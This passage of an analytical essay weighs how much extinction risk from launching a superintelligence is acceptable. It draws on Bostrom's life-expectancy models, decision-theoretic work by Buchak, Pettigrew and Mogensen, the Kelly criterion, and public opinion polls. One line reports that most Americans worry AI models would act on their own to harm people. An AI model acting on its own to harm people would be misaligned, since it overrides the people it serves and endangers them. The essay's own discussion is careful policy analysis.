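People differ widely from the average. In the worked example, if every year of life counts equally, someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years for the launch, while someone with 10 years left should want to wait about four months. People who are ill or poor also have less to lose, so Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch.

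Many philosophers and economists hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a view called prioritarianism. This view favours faster AI development because it gives more weight to people who may die before a delayed technology arrives. On average, people in poor countries have slightly fewer years left than people in rich countries. Their populations are younger, which might favour delay on its own, but they also die younger.

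Giving priority to the badly off could also favour delay. If a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life, extra centuries add little, and the worst outcome is for a young person to die in a failed launch. Bostrom thinks this view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. As evidence that old people still value their lives, the paper cites a study by Tsevat and colleagues of hospital patients aged 80 or over. More than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Those still alive a year later would give up even less.

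That study gives less support to the case for gambling. If people value their time in proportion to its length, a patient who would give up no more than one month in twelve would accept at most an 8% risk of death for a year in excellent health. These patients were old and ill, yet most were unwilling to risk much of the time they had left. They were offered better health, not a longer life, so they might accept more risk for centuries of youth. Still, this study and the Global Preference Survey, in which older people were the least willing to take risks, give some reason to doubt that the old will demand an early launch.

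### What the 97% leaves out

Critics of the paper have often attacked the 97% figure as if it were advice. One reader pointed out that if 97% of humanity were certain to die and the other 3% lived 1,400 years, the average lifespan would be the same as under a 97% risk of extinction. Almost everyone would consider that trade monstrous. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, and that it leaves out fairness and the falling value of extra years. People may also see a moral difference between killing a random part of the population and allowing technology to advance.

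The reply is partly fair, and the paper itself denies that its results support any particular policy. But the later models also produce some alarming figures. Even with a 95% risk that safety work can't reduce, launching immediately maximises life expectancy. Häggström thinks Bostrom is trying to have it both ways, by arguing for speed and then presenting the argument as a mere exploration of one moral view. The abstract does compare developing superintelligence to risky surgery without qualification. That comparison works much less well for someone who cares about people who haven't been born, since surgery on one patient doesn't endanger all of their possible descendants.

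In answer to critics, Bostrom has described the person-affecting view as one part of a more complex morality, and a part worth studying separately, much as some of Bostrom's earlier papers studied the interests of future people. This approach is reasonable, but it leaves open how much weight the view should have, and giving even a little weight to future people makes a large difference. If people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations, then in the worked example they could wait almost 20 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%.

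Another objection is that earlier generations could have reasoned the same way. They too were going to die and would have gained enormously from a cure for ageing. If generation after generation had found and taken a dangerous gamble on immortality, humanity would probably have died out long ago. A defender of the person-affecting view can answer that people who never exist have no cause for complaint. But that answer probably makes the view look worse to most people, because they are glad their ancestors didn't take such risks.

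People also want things that their own life expectancy doesn't measure. They want their children to grow up, and many want humanity to continue after they die. Bostrom considers love for family and expects its effects to roughly cancel out, since grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake, while the young may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake. This argument works for people someone knows, but it doesn't cover the wish for humanity to continue, which Bostrom left for a separate analysis of extinction risk.

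People disagree about how strong that wish is. Bostrom has pointed out that governments spend far less on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste than on the comfort of people now alive. Critics replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding whether there are any. Both can be right, because a person who spends almost nothing on the distant future might still refuse a gamble that could end it. Ordinary budget decisions never involve choosing whether future people will exist.

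Häggström doubts that anyone could put people's real preferences into a model like this. A supporter of fast development could answer that people are confused, and that on reflection they would want the longest expected life. Häggström calls this paternalism and rejects it when it means accepting a high chance that everyone dies. He also criticises the paper for never mentioning consent. A forecast depends less on what people would want on reflection than on how they will vote or protest, and a calculation most of them find repugnant is unlikely to persuade them to support a launch.

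All of these models also treat death as the worst possible outcome. The post *Possible Divergence in AGI Risk Tolerance between Selfish and Altruistic agents* mentions the danger of AI that keeps people alive in terrible suffering. A purely selfish person might refuse the gamble for that reason alone, unless they were confident they could end their life in time.

### Selfish and altruistic limits

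A simpler model, which Bostrom cites, makes the conflict between present and future people precise. Binder published it in 2021 to find the launch date that gives humanity the best chance of surviving in the long run. While the world waits, something else might destroy it, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Waiting is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion than this background danger lowers the chance of surviving until then. If h is the annual background danger and r is again the rate at which safety work reduces the risk, the launch should take place when the risk has fallen to

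h / (h + r)

The same formula works almost exactly for a selfish person, whose background danger is their own chance of dying. The table again starts from a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year.

| What the decision-maker wants to preserve | Annual background danger | Risk at launch | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own life | 2.5% | 19% | 9 years |
| Humanity | 0.1% | 0.9% | 38 years |

The selfish person accepts about twenty times as much risk, although both agree on all the facts. The 0.1% is only an illustration. Someone acting for humanity's sake who thought the world had a 1% chance of destroying itself each year without superintelligence would launch at a risk of about 9%.

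"Selfish" is slightly misleading here. A commenter on the *Possible Divergence* post argued that the divide is between people who give great weight to the long-term future and people who don't. Someone who would die to save strangers, but who counts only people alive today, would choose the same launch date as the average selfish person. A doctor who wants to save dying patients could support a dangerous launch entirely out of compassion.

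Binder's model also shows how safety research could backfire. Suppose a new technique reduced the risk of extinction from a launch from 25% to 15%. That would still be far too high for someone who wanted to preserve humanity, but low enough for a developer who cared only about living people. A government that feared destruction in a war might accept an even higher risk. If either would otherwise have waited long enough for the risk to fall further, the technique could make extinction more likely by leading them to launch sooner.

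## Risking one's own life and risking everyone's

Someone who thinks utopia would be ten times as good as the present has reason to accept a 10% risk of death to reach it. But anyone who launches a superintelligence also endangers other people, who may value utopia less or be more cautious. In *Are you anti-technology?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that customers should decide for themselves whether to use an invention that endangers only them, as long as they choose freely and understand the dangers. They even defend some technologies that hurt bystanders. For example, they think industrialisation left the world better off even though London's coal smoke caused a lot of lung cancer. So their objection to gambling on superintelligence depends on how many people are at stake and how bad they think the odds are, as well as on bystanders' lack of consent.

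Many people would consider odds of 90 to 10 quite good, so consent matters more for them. Thoma (2023), in *Taking risks on behalf of another*, sets out three positions on choosing for others: the person choosing may use any rational risk attitude, must use one particular attitude, or must defer to the people affected.

### Risk attitude as a separate part of preference

Under expected utility theory, people can be risk averse only because extra amounts of a good thing are worth less to them. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, gives an example that doesn't fit this. A birdwatcher called Sheila enjoys every new species equally. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species, and at another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second reserve has the higher expected utility, 50 against 49, but choosing the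 first seems rational.

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory that permits Sheila's choice, called risk-weighted expected utility. As Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, explains, a person's choice depends on three things: how much they value each outcome, how likely they think it is, and how much weight they give to better outcomes compared with worse ones. A risk function, r, represents the third. For a gamble with two outcomes,

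value of the gamble = worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

where p is the probability of the better outcome. The worse outcome counts in full because the person is sure to get at least that much. If r(p) equals p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. For a cautious person, r(p) is smaller than p. If it is p², an even chance of 100 species is worth only 25 to Sheila, and she goes to the first reserve.

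In the 90/10 vote, suppose extinction is worth 0, the status quo is worth 1, and utopia is worth U. A voter who squares probabilities values a yes at 0.81U, and so votes yes if U is above 1.23, compared with 1.11 under expected utility. If the risk of extinction is 50%, U must be above 4 for this voter to vote yes, compared with 2 under expected utility.

Buchak thinks a wide range of risk attitudes is reasonable, because no argument shows how much a person should care about avoiding bad outcomes compared with having a chance of very good ones. But someone who never leaves home for fear of a car accident is too cautious, even if their preferences are consistent. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) suggests that giving the worse half of the possible outcomes five times the weight of the better half is close to the limit of reasonable caution, and calls this figure very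 speculative. With that weighting, r(0.5) is one sixth, and if r is a power of p, the exponent is about 2.6. The table shows how much utopia must be worth before each voter accepts the gamble.

| Extinction risk | Expected utility | Probabilities squared | Near the limit of reasonable caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.23 | 1.31 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 385 |

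Risk attitudes matter a great deal when extinction is likely and very little when it is unlikely. At a 10% risk, even a voter near the limit of reasonable risk aversion accepts the gamble if utopia is about 1.33 times as good as the present. Prospect theory gives a typical voter a higher threshold, 1.49 times, mainly because it includes loss aversion and Buchak's theory does not. So reasonable risk aversion, in Buchak's sense, doesn't explain why anyone who believed the gamble offered a thousand-year life would refuse it at a 1% risk.

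### Choosing for people whose attitudes are unknown

Buchak's rule for choosing on behalf of another person follows from four premises.

1. Reasonable people can agree on the probabilities and the value of each outcome and still differ in how much risk they would take.
2. If we know another person's risk attitude, we should use it when we choose for them.
3. If we don't know it, we shouldn't expose them to a risk that they could reasonably refuse.
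4. The only risks that nobody could reasonably refuse are those that even the most cautious reasonable person would take.

We should therefore choose as if the other person had the most cautious reasonable attitude, unless we know that they don't.

The third premise is the most contentious. Buchak supports it with the case of an acquaintance who has a sore shoulder. The cause is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle agonising. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and slightly relieve a pulled muscle. Many people would try heat on themselves, but Buchak thinks they should give the acquaintance ice. This differs from buying ice cream for someone without knowing which flavour they like, where an arbitrary choice is fine.

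Buchak's explanation is that people who end up badly off are owed a stronger justification than people who end up fairly well off. But someone left with an untreated spasm could also complain, and Buchak admits not knowing why complaints about too much risk should outweigh complaints about too much caution. The asymmetry does match ordinary practice. A driver whose seat belts are broken should ask the passengers before setting off, but doesn't need their permission to repair the belts and arrive late.

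The rule is less strict than it sounds when applied to the 90/10 vote. A developer deciding for other people would have to treat them all as near the limit of caution, but this raises the required value of utopia only from 1.11 to about 1.31. The developer's larger problem is that the rule doesn't specify how much other people value utopia. Someone content with an ordinary life might value it at 1.05, and would then reject the gamble even if they simply maximised expected utility.

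The rule matters more when the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain. In Buchak's example of climate policy, leaving emissions unrestricted gives future people 500 units if all goes well, but raises the chance of a catastrophe in which they lose 10,000 units from 1% to 5%. Unrestricted emissions have the higher expected utility. But a cautious person who raises probabilities to the power of 2.5 prefers the restrictions, and since we don't know how cautious future people will be, Buchak would choose the restrictions for them.

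### Many people, one gamble

People in a group may have different attitudes to risk, and some of those attitudes may be known. Buchak considers requiring everyone's agreement before a group takes more than the most cautious level of risk, but doesn't endorse this because it would ignore the preferences of bolder people.

Pettigrew prefers a compromise in which everyone's attitude to risk counts, but cautious people's count for more. In one example, eight hikers are roped together on a mountain, and their leader can't consult the others and must decide whether to go on. If the leader falls, all of them will be badly hurt. They agree on the odds and on the value of reaching the summit, but three of them would rather turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back. But Pettigrew also thinks a government may build nuclear power stations even though a few reasonable people find them too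 dangerous, and that a one in a million chance that someone would refuse a risk isn't enough to rule it out. If the world voted on superintelligence, a narrow majority in favor wouldn't be enough by this standard, but a handful of objectors couldn't block it either.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, explain intuitions about the hikers differently. They think most people's intuition comes from a duty not to expose others to serious harm without their consent. This also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but promising operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing how cautious the patient generally is. If they are right, the people who voted no would have a complaint even if they were no more risk averse than everyone else.

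Combining different people's risk attitudes is also harder than it looks. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen, 2024) describes two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, whose winnings depend on which of 100 lottery tickets is drawn.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $0 | Afryea $5m, Beom-seok $1m | Afryea $0, Beom-seok $1m |
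| Second option | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $0 | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $5m | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $0 |

The second option gives Afryea a certain $1 million instead of a gamble with a 1% chance of nothing. It gives Beom-seok a 10% chance of $5 million instead of an 11% chance of $1 million. Many people would prefer the second option in either position, and Buchak's theory allows this. Suppose Afryea and Beom-seok both prefer it. Whichever ticket comes up, the two options pay the same two amounts and can differ only in who gets which, so someone who cares only about the total has no reason to prefer either option.

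Mogensen concludes that respecting people's attitudes to risk means working out what the gamble is worth to each person and then combining the results. Pettigrew instead combines these attitudes into a single one and applies that to everyone's total welfare, which can mean ignoring what every person wants. In *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, Nebel finds a similar conflict in Buchak's argument about how a society should share out benefits.

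For people now alive, the 90/10 vote largely avoids this puzzle, because they all die or all reach utopia. People who may never be born are harder to include. They have no level of welfare in the outcome where humanity dies out, so Mogensen argues that the gamble has no defined value for them. We may still have reasons to care whether they exist, but respect for their risk attitudes isn't one of them. The philosopher Kumar thinks we should not give up the idea that a risky policy can wrong people in the further future. Even so, our choices affect what those people will be like. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine parents whose child would grow up cautious in a quiet suburb and bold in a city centre, so the child has no fixed attitude for them to respect when they decide where to live. Similarly, people raised in a safe utopia might be much bolder or more timid than people raised without one.

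If Mogensen is right, Buchak's rule mainly protects people who already exist. These are the same people whose life expectancy Bostrom calculates, so applying the rule can't answer critics who say Bostrom's analysis lacks concern for humanity's future.

### When risk aversion favours an earlier end

Risk aversion doesn't always favour keeping humanity alive. Pettigrew's main argument concerns longtermism, the view that the most urgent priority is to give humanity a long and good future. In Pettigrew's model, humanity might have a billion very happy years, a billion miserable ones, a mediocre future or an early extinction. The probability of the long happy future is one in 100,000, and that of the long miserable one is one in ten million. Their values are equally far above and below zero, and so extreme that the other two outcomes hardly affect the calculation.

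A donor can pay to make extinction slightly more or less likely, which changes the chances of all the other futures in proportion. Under expected utility, preventing extinction is clearly better, since the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one. But if the donor raises probabilities to the power of 1.5, which is less cautious than squaring them, the happy future gets a weight of about 3 in 100 million and the miserable one about 15 in 100 million. Pettigrew finds that any higher exponent makes hastening extinction the better choice. Pettigrew intends this as a challenge to longtermists and is agnostic about what they should conclude.

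Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that there are better ways to avoid a miserable future, such as working to prevent permanent totalitarianism. Turning a miserable future into a happy one is better than turning it into extinction, whatever one's attitude to risk. They also doubt that extinction could happen peacefully. It would more plausibly involve wars or dangerous AI, which could leave survivors in the kind of future the donor wanted to avoid.

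Pettigrew's result also depends on the long happy future being very improbable. If it had a 10% chance and the miserable future a 0.1% chance, the ratio would still be 100 to 1. But someone who squared probabilities would give the happy future a weight of 0.01 and the miserable one 0.002, so they would want to prevent extinction.

In the 90/10 vote, risk aversion favours voting no because extinction is the worst of its possible outcomes. But someone who thought that humanity might fall into a lasting tyranny without superintelligence could vote yes out of caution, while anyone who feared that superintelligence would create such a tyranny would have even more reason to vote no.

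### Compensation, justification and fair exchange

Almost everything people do puts others at some risk, so philosophers have looked for a principle that permits driving but forbids recklessness. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick considers letting people do dangerous things as long as they compensate anyone they harm. This fails when the harm is death, because the victim can't be compensated. Nozick therefore accepts that a community may forbid some risky activities, but thinks it must compensate people who lose an ordinary part of life as a result, such as someone with epilepsy who is forbidden to drive.

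After an extinction there would be nobody to pay or be paid, so a developer would have to compensate everyone in advance. At Jones's figure of $10 million per life, a 10% risk of death would cost $1 million per person, or about $8 quadrillion for the whole world. That is roughly 70 times what the world economy produces in a year. The estimate is rough, because people in poorer countries would accept less money and the $10 million figure comes from much smaller risks. A supporter of the gamble could argue that the chance of utopia is itself the compensation, but it would be enough only for people who would have voted yes anyway, such as expected-utility maximisers for whom U is above 1.11.

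T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) offers a different test, known as contractualism. An act is wrong if every principle that would permit it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. Mogensen thinks Buchak's rule for choosing on behalf of others fits best with this kind of theory. Later contractualists disagree about whether to consider each person's prospects in advance or what actually happens to them. Johann Frick defends considering their prospects.

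If we judge the gamble by people's prospects, a healthy 30-year-old who values utopia at 1.05 can object to taking it, because it would lower their expected utility from 1 to 0.945. But a dying patient can object to refusing it, because that would take away their only chance of a much longer life. Whether either objection is grounds for reasonable rejection depends on how the two compare, and the patient may have more to lose. Kumar mentions a duty not to put others at risk for trivial benefits, but a cure for ageing is hardly trivial. If we judge the gamble by what actually happens, taking it looks much worse if it ends in extinction, because everyone then has a very serious complaint and nobody has gained anything.

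The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but each benefits from being free to drive. The developers of a superintelligence would endanger billions of people who pose no comparable danger to them. A single company that decided for everyone would fall far short of Hansson's standard. A world vote would come closer if everyone shared in the gains.

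Under all three approaches, developers' own willingness to take the gamble does not justify it. Settling the 90/10 vote also requires further facts under each approach, such as who would receive the benefits and whether waiting would make the technology safer.

### Bets that stake everything

The blogger Scott Alexander has argued against gambling on AI with a rule from betting. In 1956, the physicist John Kelly worked out how much of their money a gambler should stake on each of a long series of favourable bets to make it grow as fast as possible:

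share to stake = p − q / b

Here p is the probability of winning, q is the probability of losing, and b is the odds (the profit on each dollar staked if the bet wins). For a bet that doubles the stake 90% of the time and otherwise loses it, the share is 0.9 − 0.1/1, or 80%. Better odds raise the share, but it stays below 100% as long as there is any chance of losing.

Alexander, responding to Aaronson's essay on AI, agreed that society has been too timid about technologies such as nuclear power. But building a technology that could destroy the world means staking everything, which the Kelly rule never permits. A gambler who stakes everything on the 90% bet every time has a 35% chance of having any money left after ten rounds and about a 0.5% chance after fifty. The average payoff is enormous, but nearly all of it goes to a tiny number of lucky gamblers.

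The main objection is that the rule assumes repeated bets. The Kelly gambler holds money back because there will be more good bets later, but building superintelligence may be a single decision. For a single bet, the rule is right only for someone whose utility rises with the logarithm of their wealth, which makes losing everything infinitely bad. If extinction were infinitely bad, no utopia would justify even a one-in-a-billion risk of it. People accept a small risk of death when they board a plane, so they clearly don't treat their own deaths as infinitely bad.

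Buchak points out that repetition usually makes risk attitudes less important. A cautious person may prefer a certain $4 to a coin flip that pays $10 or nothing. Over a long series of flips, though, the winnings will almost certainly average close to $5 per flip, so nearly everyone should prefer the flips. But losses average out only if a person can keep playing after losing. A civilisation that gambles its existence on one dangerous technology after another can't keep playing after a loss, as harsimony's calculation of five successive gambles showed. Alexander's warning has more force in this case.

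Another objection is that AI development consists of many small steps, so society can make a small bet, see how it turns out and decide whether to make a larger one. That would follow the spirit of Kelly's advice if the early failures were small enough to survive and gave some warning of the larger danger.

### What people choose for others

Experiments suggest that people are, on average, no more cautious when taking risks for others than for themselves, though philosophers may want them to be. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney reviewed 49 studies with 7,576 participants in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (2019) and found no overall difference between the two. Polman and Wu's *Decision making for others involving risk* (2020) reviewed studies with mixed results. Some had found that people took much more risk for others, while the rest had found no difference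 or more caution. The average difference across studies was very small.

The averages don't show how results differ between kinds of decision. In medical decisions, people tend to accept less risk for others than for themselves. When choosing for someone else, they are more likely to accept a treatment that prevents a painful or deadly illness, but also more likely to refuse one that carries a risk of death. Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence with risky surgery may therefore be less persuasive to people who are considering the risk to everyone else.

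People also take fewer risks for others when they feel responsible for the result or expect to be held accountable for it. If an AI killed everyone, no one would be left to hold its developer accountable, so accountability could encourage caution only if governments or the public imposed it before launch.

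## How much AI risk the public says it would accept

Decker believes that people would risk death for immortality, while Häggström believes that the average person would refuse even a 1% risk for a thousand-year life. Pollsters could test these beliefs by asking people how much risk they would accept, but they rarely do. Most surveys about AI catastrophe measure how large people think the risk is. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), participants used a slider with one-percentage-point steps to estimate how likely AI was to cause human extinction in the next decade or two. They also chose whether AI progress should speed up, continue at its current rate, slow down or pause indefinitely. These answers don't show how much risk a participant would accept. Someone who estimates the risk at 5% and wants a slowdown might accept 4%, or no risk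 at all.

AI companies may not know what the public would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one developer zero for public consultation because the reviewers found no evidence that it had asked people how much risk they would accept.

### One percent for 20 more years

A 2025 survey of 933 Australians comes much closer to the 90/10 vote. The psychologist Noetel (2026) reports in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* that half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for a solution to climate change and 20 more years of life. Häggström's prediction therefore seems right for about half of Australians, although they turned down 20 extra years rather than the thousand-year life Häggström had in mind.

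Expected utility theory makes this refusal hard to explain. Bostrom's formula implies that someone who expects 40 more years of life and would gain another 20 could accept up to a one-in-three risk of death, or about 15% if they discount the future by 3% a year. They would refuse a 1% risk only if they valued both benefits together at less than about five months of ordinary life. Hardly anyone values 20 years so little, so people probably refused for other reasons, such as doubting the benefits or objecting to a gamble with everyone's lives. The reason matters for forecasts because people who doubt the benefits might change their minds once AI starts curing diseases, but people who object on principle probably wouldn't.

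Noetel doesn't report how much risk the other half would accept, so the result doesn't distinguish someone who would stop at 2% from someone who would go up to 50%. But anyone who would take a 10% risk for these benefits should also take a 1% risk, so at most about half of Australians would accept odds of 90 to 10 for them. More people might accept those odds for a full utopia, which is a larger prize. Noetel also cites expert forecasters who put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%. Half of the sample would reject even the lowest of these risks.

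Eighty percent of the Australians also supported delaying advanced AI by ten years if that would cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay. The ten-year delay removes less than half a percentage point of risk per year. By Riggs's estimate of deaths during a delay, each year would have to remove about a full point to be worthwhile for people now alive, assuming that AI would otherwise save their lives. Many supporters of the 50-year delay would probably die before it ended, so they were clearly not trying to maximise their own life expectancy, as the people in Bostrom's models do. However, Noetel describes the trade-off in terms of what people gain by waiting, without mentioning anything they lose, and people who expect little from AI have no reason to mind a delay.

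Ninety-four percent of respondents expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which has a risk of death of about 1 in 30 million per flight. This is the survey's most striking figure, but also its least informative about acceptable risk. A 1% risk is 300,000 times as high as the risk of a flight. If everyone who didn't refuse the 1% gamble would really have taken it, at least 44% of the sample both expected airline safety and accepted the gamble. The two questions probably measure different things. People give up nothing by saying that an industry should meet a strict standard, and they may relax that standard when offered something valuable in exchange. The question about a 1% risk is better evidence because people had to weigh the danger against a benefit to answer it.

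### Can people tell 1% from 5%?

A question about a 1% risk is useful only if people have a reasonable sense of how large 1% is, and their answers about extinction give some reason to doubt that they do. When the polling company Roy Morgan asked 1,413 Australians in October 2025 whether AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades, 75% said no. But *Australians are concerned about AI risks* reports an earlier survey in which about a third of Australians thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years. The longer period explains some of the difference, but probably not all of it, because an event can present a risk even if it is very unlikely.

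Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100 and got similarly puzzling answers. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%, which is higher than the most pessimistic of Noetel's forecasters gave for a catastrophe. Some respondents may believe the risk is that high, while others may have used 15% to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

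*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) criticises surveys that ask AI researchers for the probability of a catastrophe, because the answers hide how uncertain and varied the researchers' views are. The problem is likely to be worse among the public, since most people have never had to think about such a probability. Sliders that move in whole percentage points make it worse still, because respondents can't choose one in a thousand, which is still far higher than the risk of dying on a flight.

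Researchers could reduce the problem by borrowing from the standard gamble. They could offer each person the same benefits at risks of 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, and describe each risk as a number of people in a crowd. If someone accepted the first two risks and refused the others, the highest risk they would accept would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Someone who refused all four would probably reject the trade at any risk. Researchers can't use the Australian result to distinguish between these two kinds of people.

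### How people judge extinction

People's answers also depend on how bad they think extinction would be, and that judgment changes with how extinction is described. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. A large majority ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked this majority whether the step from no catastrophe to 80% dead was worse than the step from 80% dead to extinction, or the reverse.

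Someone who counts deaths will choose the first step, because it kills four times as many people as the second, while someone who cares most about humanity's future will choose the second, because survivors of the first could rebuild. Schubert and colleagues say that people who choose the second step find extinction "uniquely bad". They put different versions of the question to 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States.

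| Version of the question | Britain: extinction uniquely bad | United States: extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% |
| It leaves people unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, but a long and wonderful future awaits if humanity survives | 77% | 67% |

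In the basic version, most people seem to focus on the victims and give little thought to the future. They see a 10% risk of extinction as only somewhat worse than a 10% risk of losing 80% of humanity, so they may think much as Jones does, treating extinction as the sum of individual deaths. But a few sentences about the future changed many answers, so these judgments don't look settled.

The last row is the most relevant to the 90/10 vote because it also involves a utopia. In the experiment, people reach the utopia as long as humanity survives, but in the vote they reach it only by taking the gamble. A supporter of fast development can describe utopia as something only superintelligence will bring, which makes ordinary life look poor by comparison. An opponent can describe the same utopia as something humanity will reach anyway if it is careful, so the gamble puts it at risk. A pollster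 could probably raise or lower the risk people say they would accept by choosing between these descriptions.

People don't seem to expect a utopia unless someone describes one. In a separate study, Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans how good the future would be if humanity didn't go extinct. On a scale where 4 meant about as good as the present and 7 meant much better, the average answer was 4.5. If most people think this way, they have little reason to gamble, even if they are willing to take risks. This may help explain why so many Australians refused a 1% risk.

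### Slowing down, pausing and banning

Polls about the pace of AI are much more common than polls about acceptable risk, and their respondents mostly favour restraint. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll of 2,140 Americans in late September 2026. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, a quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) chose "too quickly". The poll is fairly strong evidence because a research centre with no obvious stake in the answer conducted it using a probability-based panel.

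According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans in September 2026 wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

Opposition is stronger when pollsters ask specifically about superintelligence. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of American voters oppose companies building it. In *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), 64% of 2,000 adults wanted no superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or wanted none at all, and only 5% wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible. *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that 68% of voters support a proposed law to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.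 These results are consistent with the CBS poll if people like the AI they use but don't want companies to build something far more powerful.

The 64% who want proof of safety, or no superhuman AI at all, could accept very different levels of risk. No one can prove that a new technology is perfectly safe, so some of them may want what amounts to a permanent ban. Others may only want scientists to be reasonably confident, and accept a risk of 1% or 2%. These respondents also didn't have to consider how long the proof might take or who would die in the meantime.

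The Future of Life Institute campaigns against a race to superintelligence, so it has an interest in these answers, though its figures may still be right. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a poll for a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a politician whom the AI industry had opposed in a congressional race. Half of the 1,502 voters in that poll said AI was moving too fast, a smaller share than in the independent September poll.

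The answers a poll offers can affect its results more than its sponsor does. In Talbot Mills Research's *Data Privacy, Data Centres and Copyright* (2026), which collects polling for an Australian campaign, 36% of respondents chose strict rules for AI when they could also choose a balanced approach, and 69% did when the pollsters removed that option. Noetel also found that 72% of Australians wanted the government to put managing AI's risks ahead of driving innovation, but this result deserves less confidence because many of them might have preferred to do both.

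A larger experiment dealt with this by making people trade one aim against others. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed pairs of hypothetical regulations to 14,239 people in seven countries. Each regulation aimed at safety or innovation, put governments or companies in charge, and was national or international in scope. The researchers combined these features at random to measure how much each affected people's choices. People chose regulations aimed at safety about 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation (roughly 56% against 44%).

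The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, modest in India, and too small to be statistically significant in China. Well-educated people with high incomes and professional or managerial jobs also cared less about safety than others. If these differences extend to superintelligence, the Chinese government would face less public pressure for caution than the American one, and the people with the most influence would be less cautious than the average voter. But the regulations concerned AI in workplaces, policing and war, where even the worst outcomes are far less severe than extinction.

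### Not giving up on the benefits

Americans don't reject AI outright. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* and asked how far they agreed with several moral claims. The table combines "somewhat agree", "agree" and "strongly agree" into one figure, and the three levels of disagreement into another.

| Claim | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
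|---|---|---|---|
| Given the potential benefits, it would be irresponsible not to create AI | 36% | 31% | 34% |
| Humanity has a moral obligation to take advantage of AI | 27% | 30% | 44% |
| Humanity should not have the power to create AI | 29% | 25% | 46% |
| It is wrong to create AI, regardless of the potential benefits | 27% | 24% | 50% |

Eom and colleagues see a slight preference for pursuing AI's benefits, but the table supports only the conclusion that most people neither condemn AI nor feel obliged to build it. About half reject the idea that creating AI is wrong regardless of its benefits, so they seem open to weighing benefits against risks, as the third premise requires.

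But these respondents probably weren't thinking about superintelligence. The survey introduced AI with examples such as self-driving cars and apps that recommend films. Someone can think it would be irresponsible not to create those and still refuse any risk of extinction. Also, 49% of respondents thought AI would be mostly or very risky for society, but only 24% thought so for themselves. People who had extinction in mind should have given similar answers to both questions, because it would kill them along with everyone else.

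### Worried voters with other priorities

Even voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction rarely rank it among their most important political issues. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from late May and early June 2026. Twenty-seven percent thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely and left AI off their list.

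These figures imply that about 2% of voters both expected extinction and made AI a priority, which is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with 5 or 6% of everyone else. The percentages are rounded, so the comparison is rough, but believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to have made surprisingly little difference to what people wanted politicians to work on.

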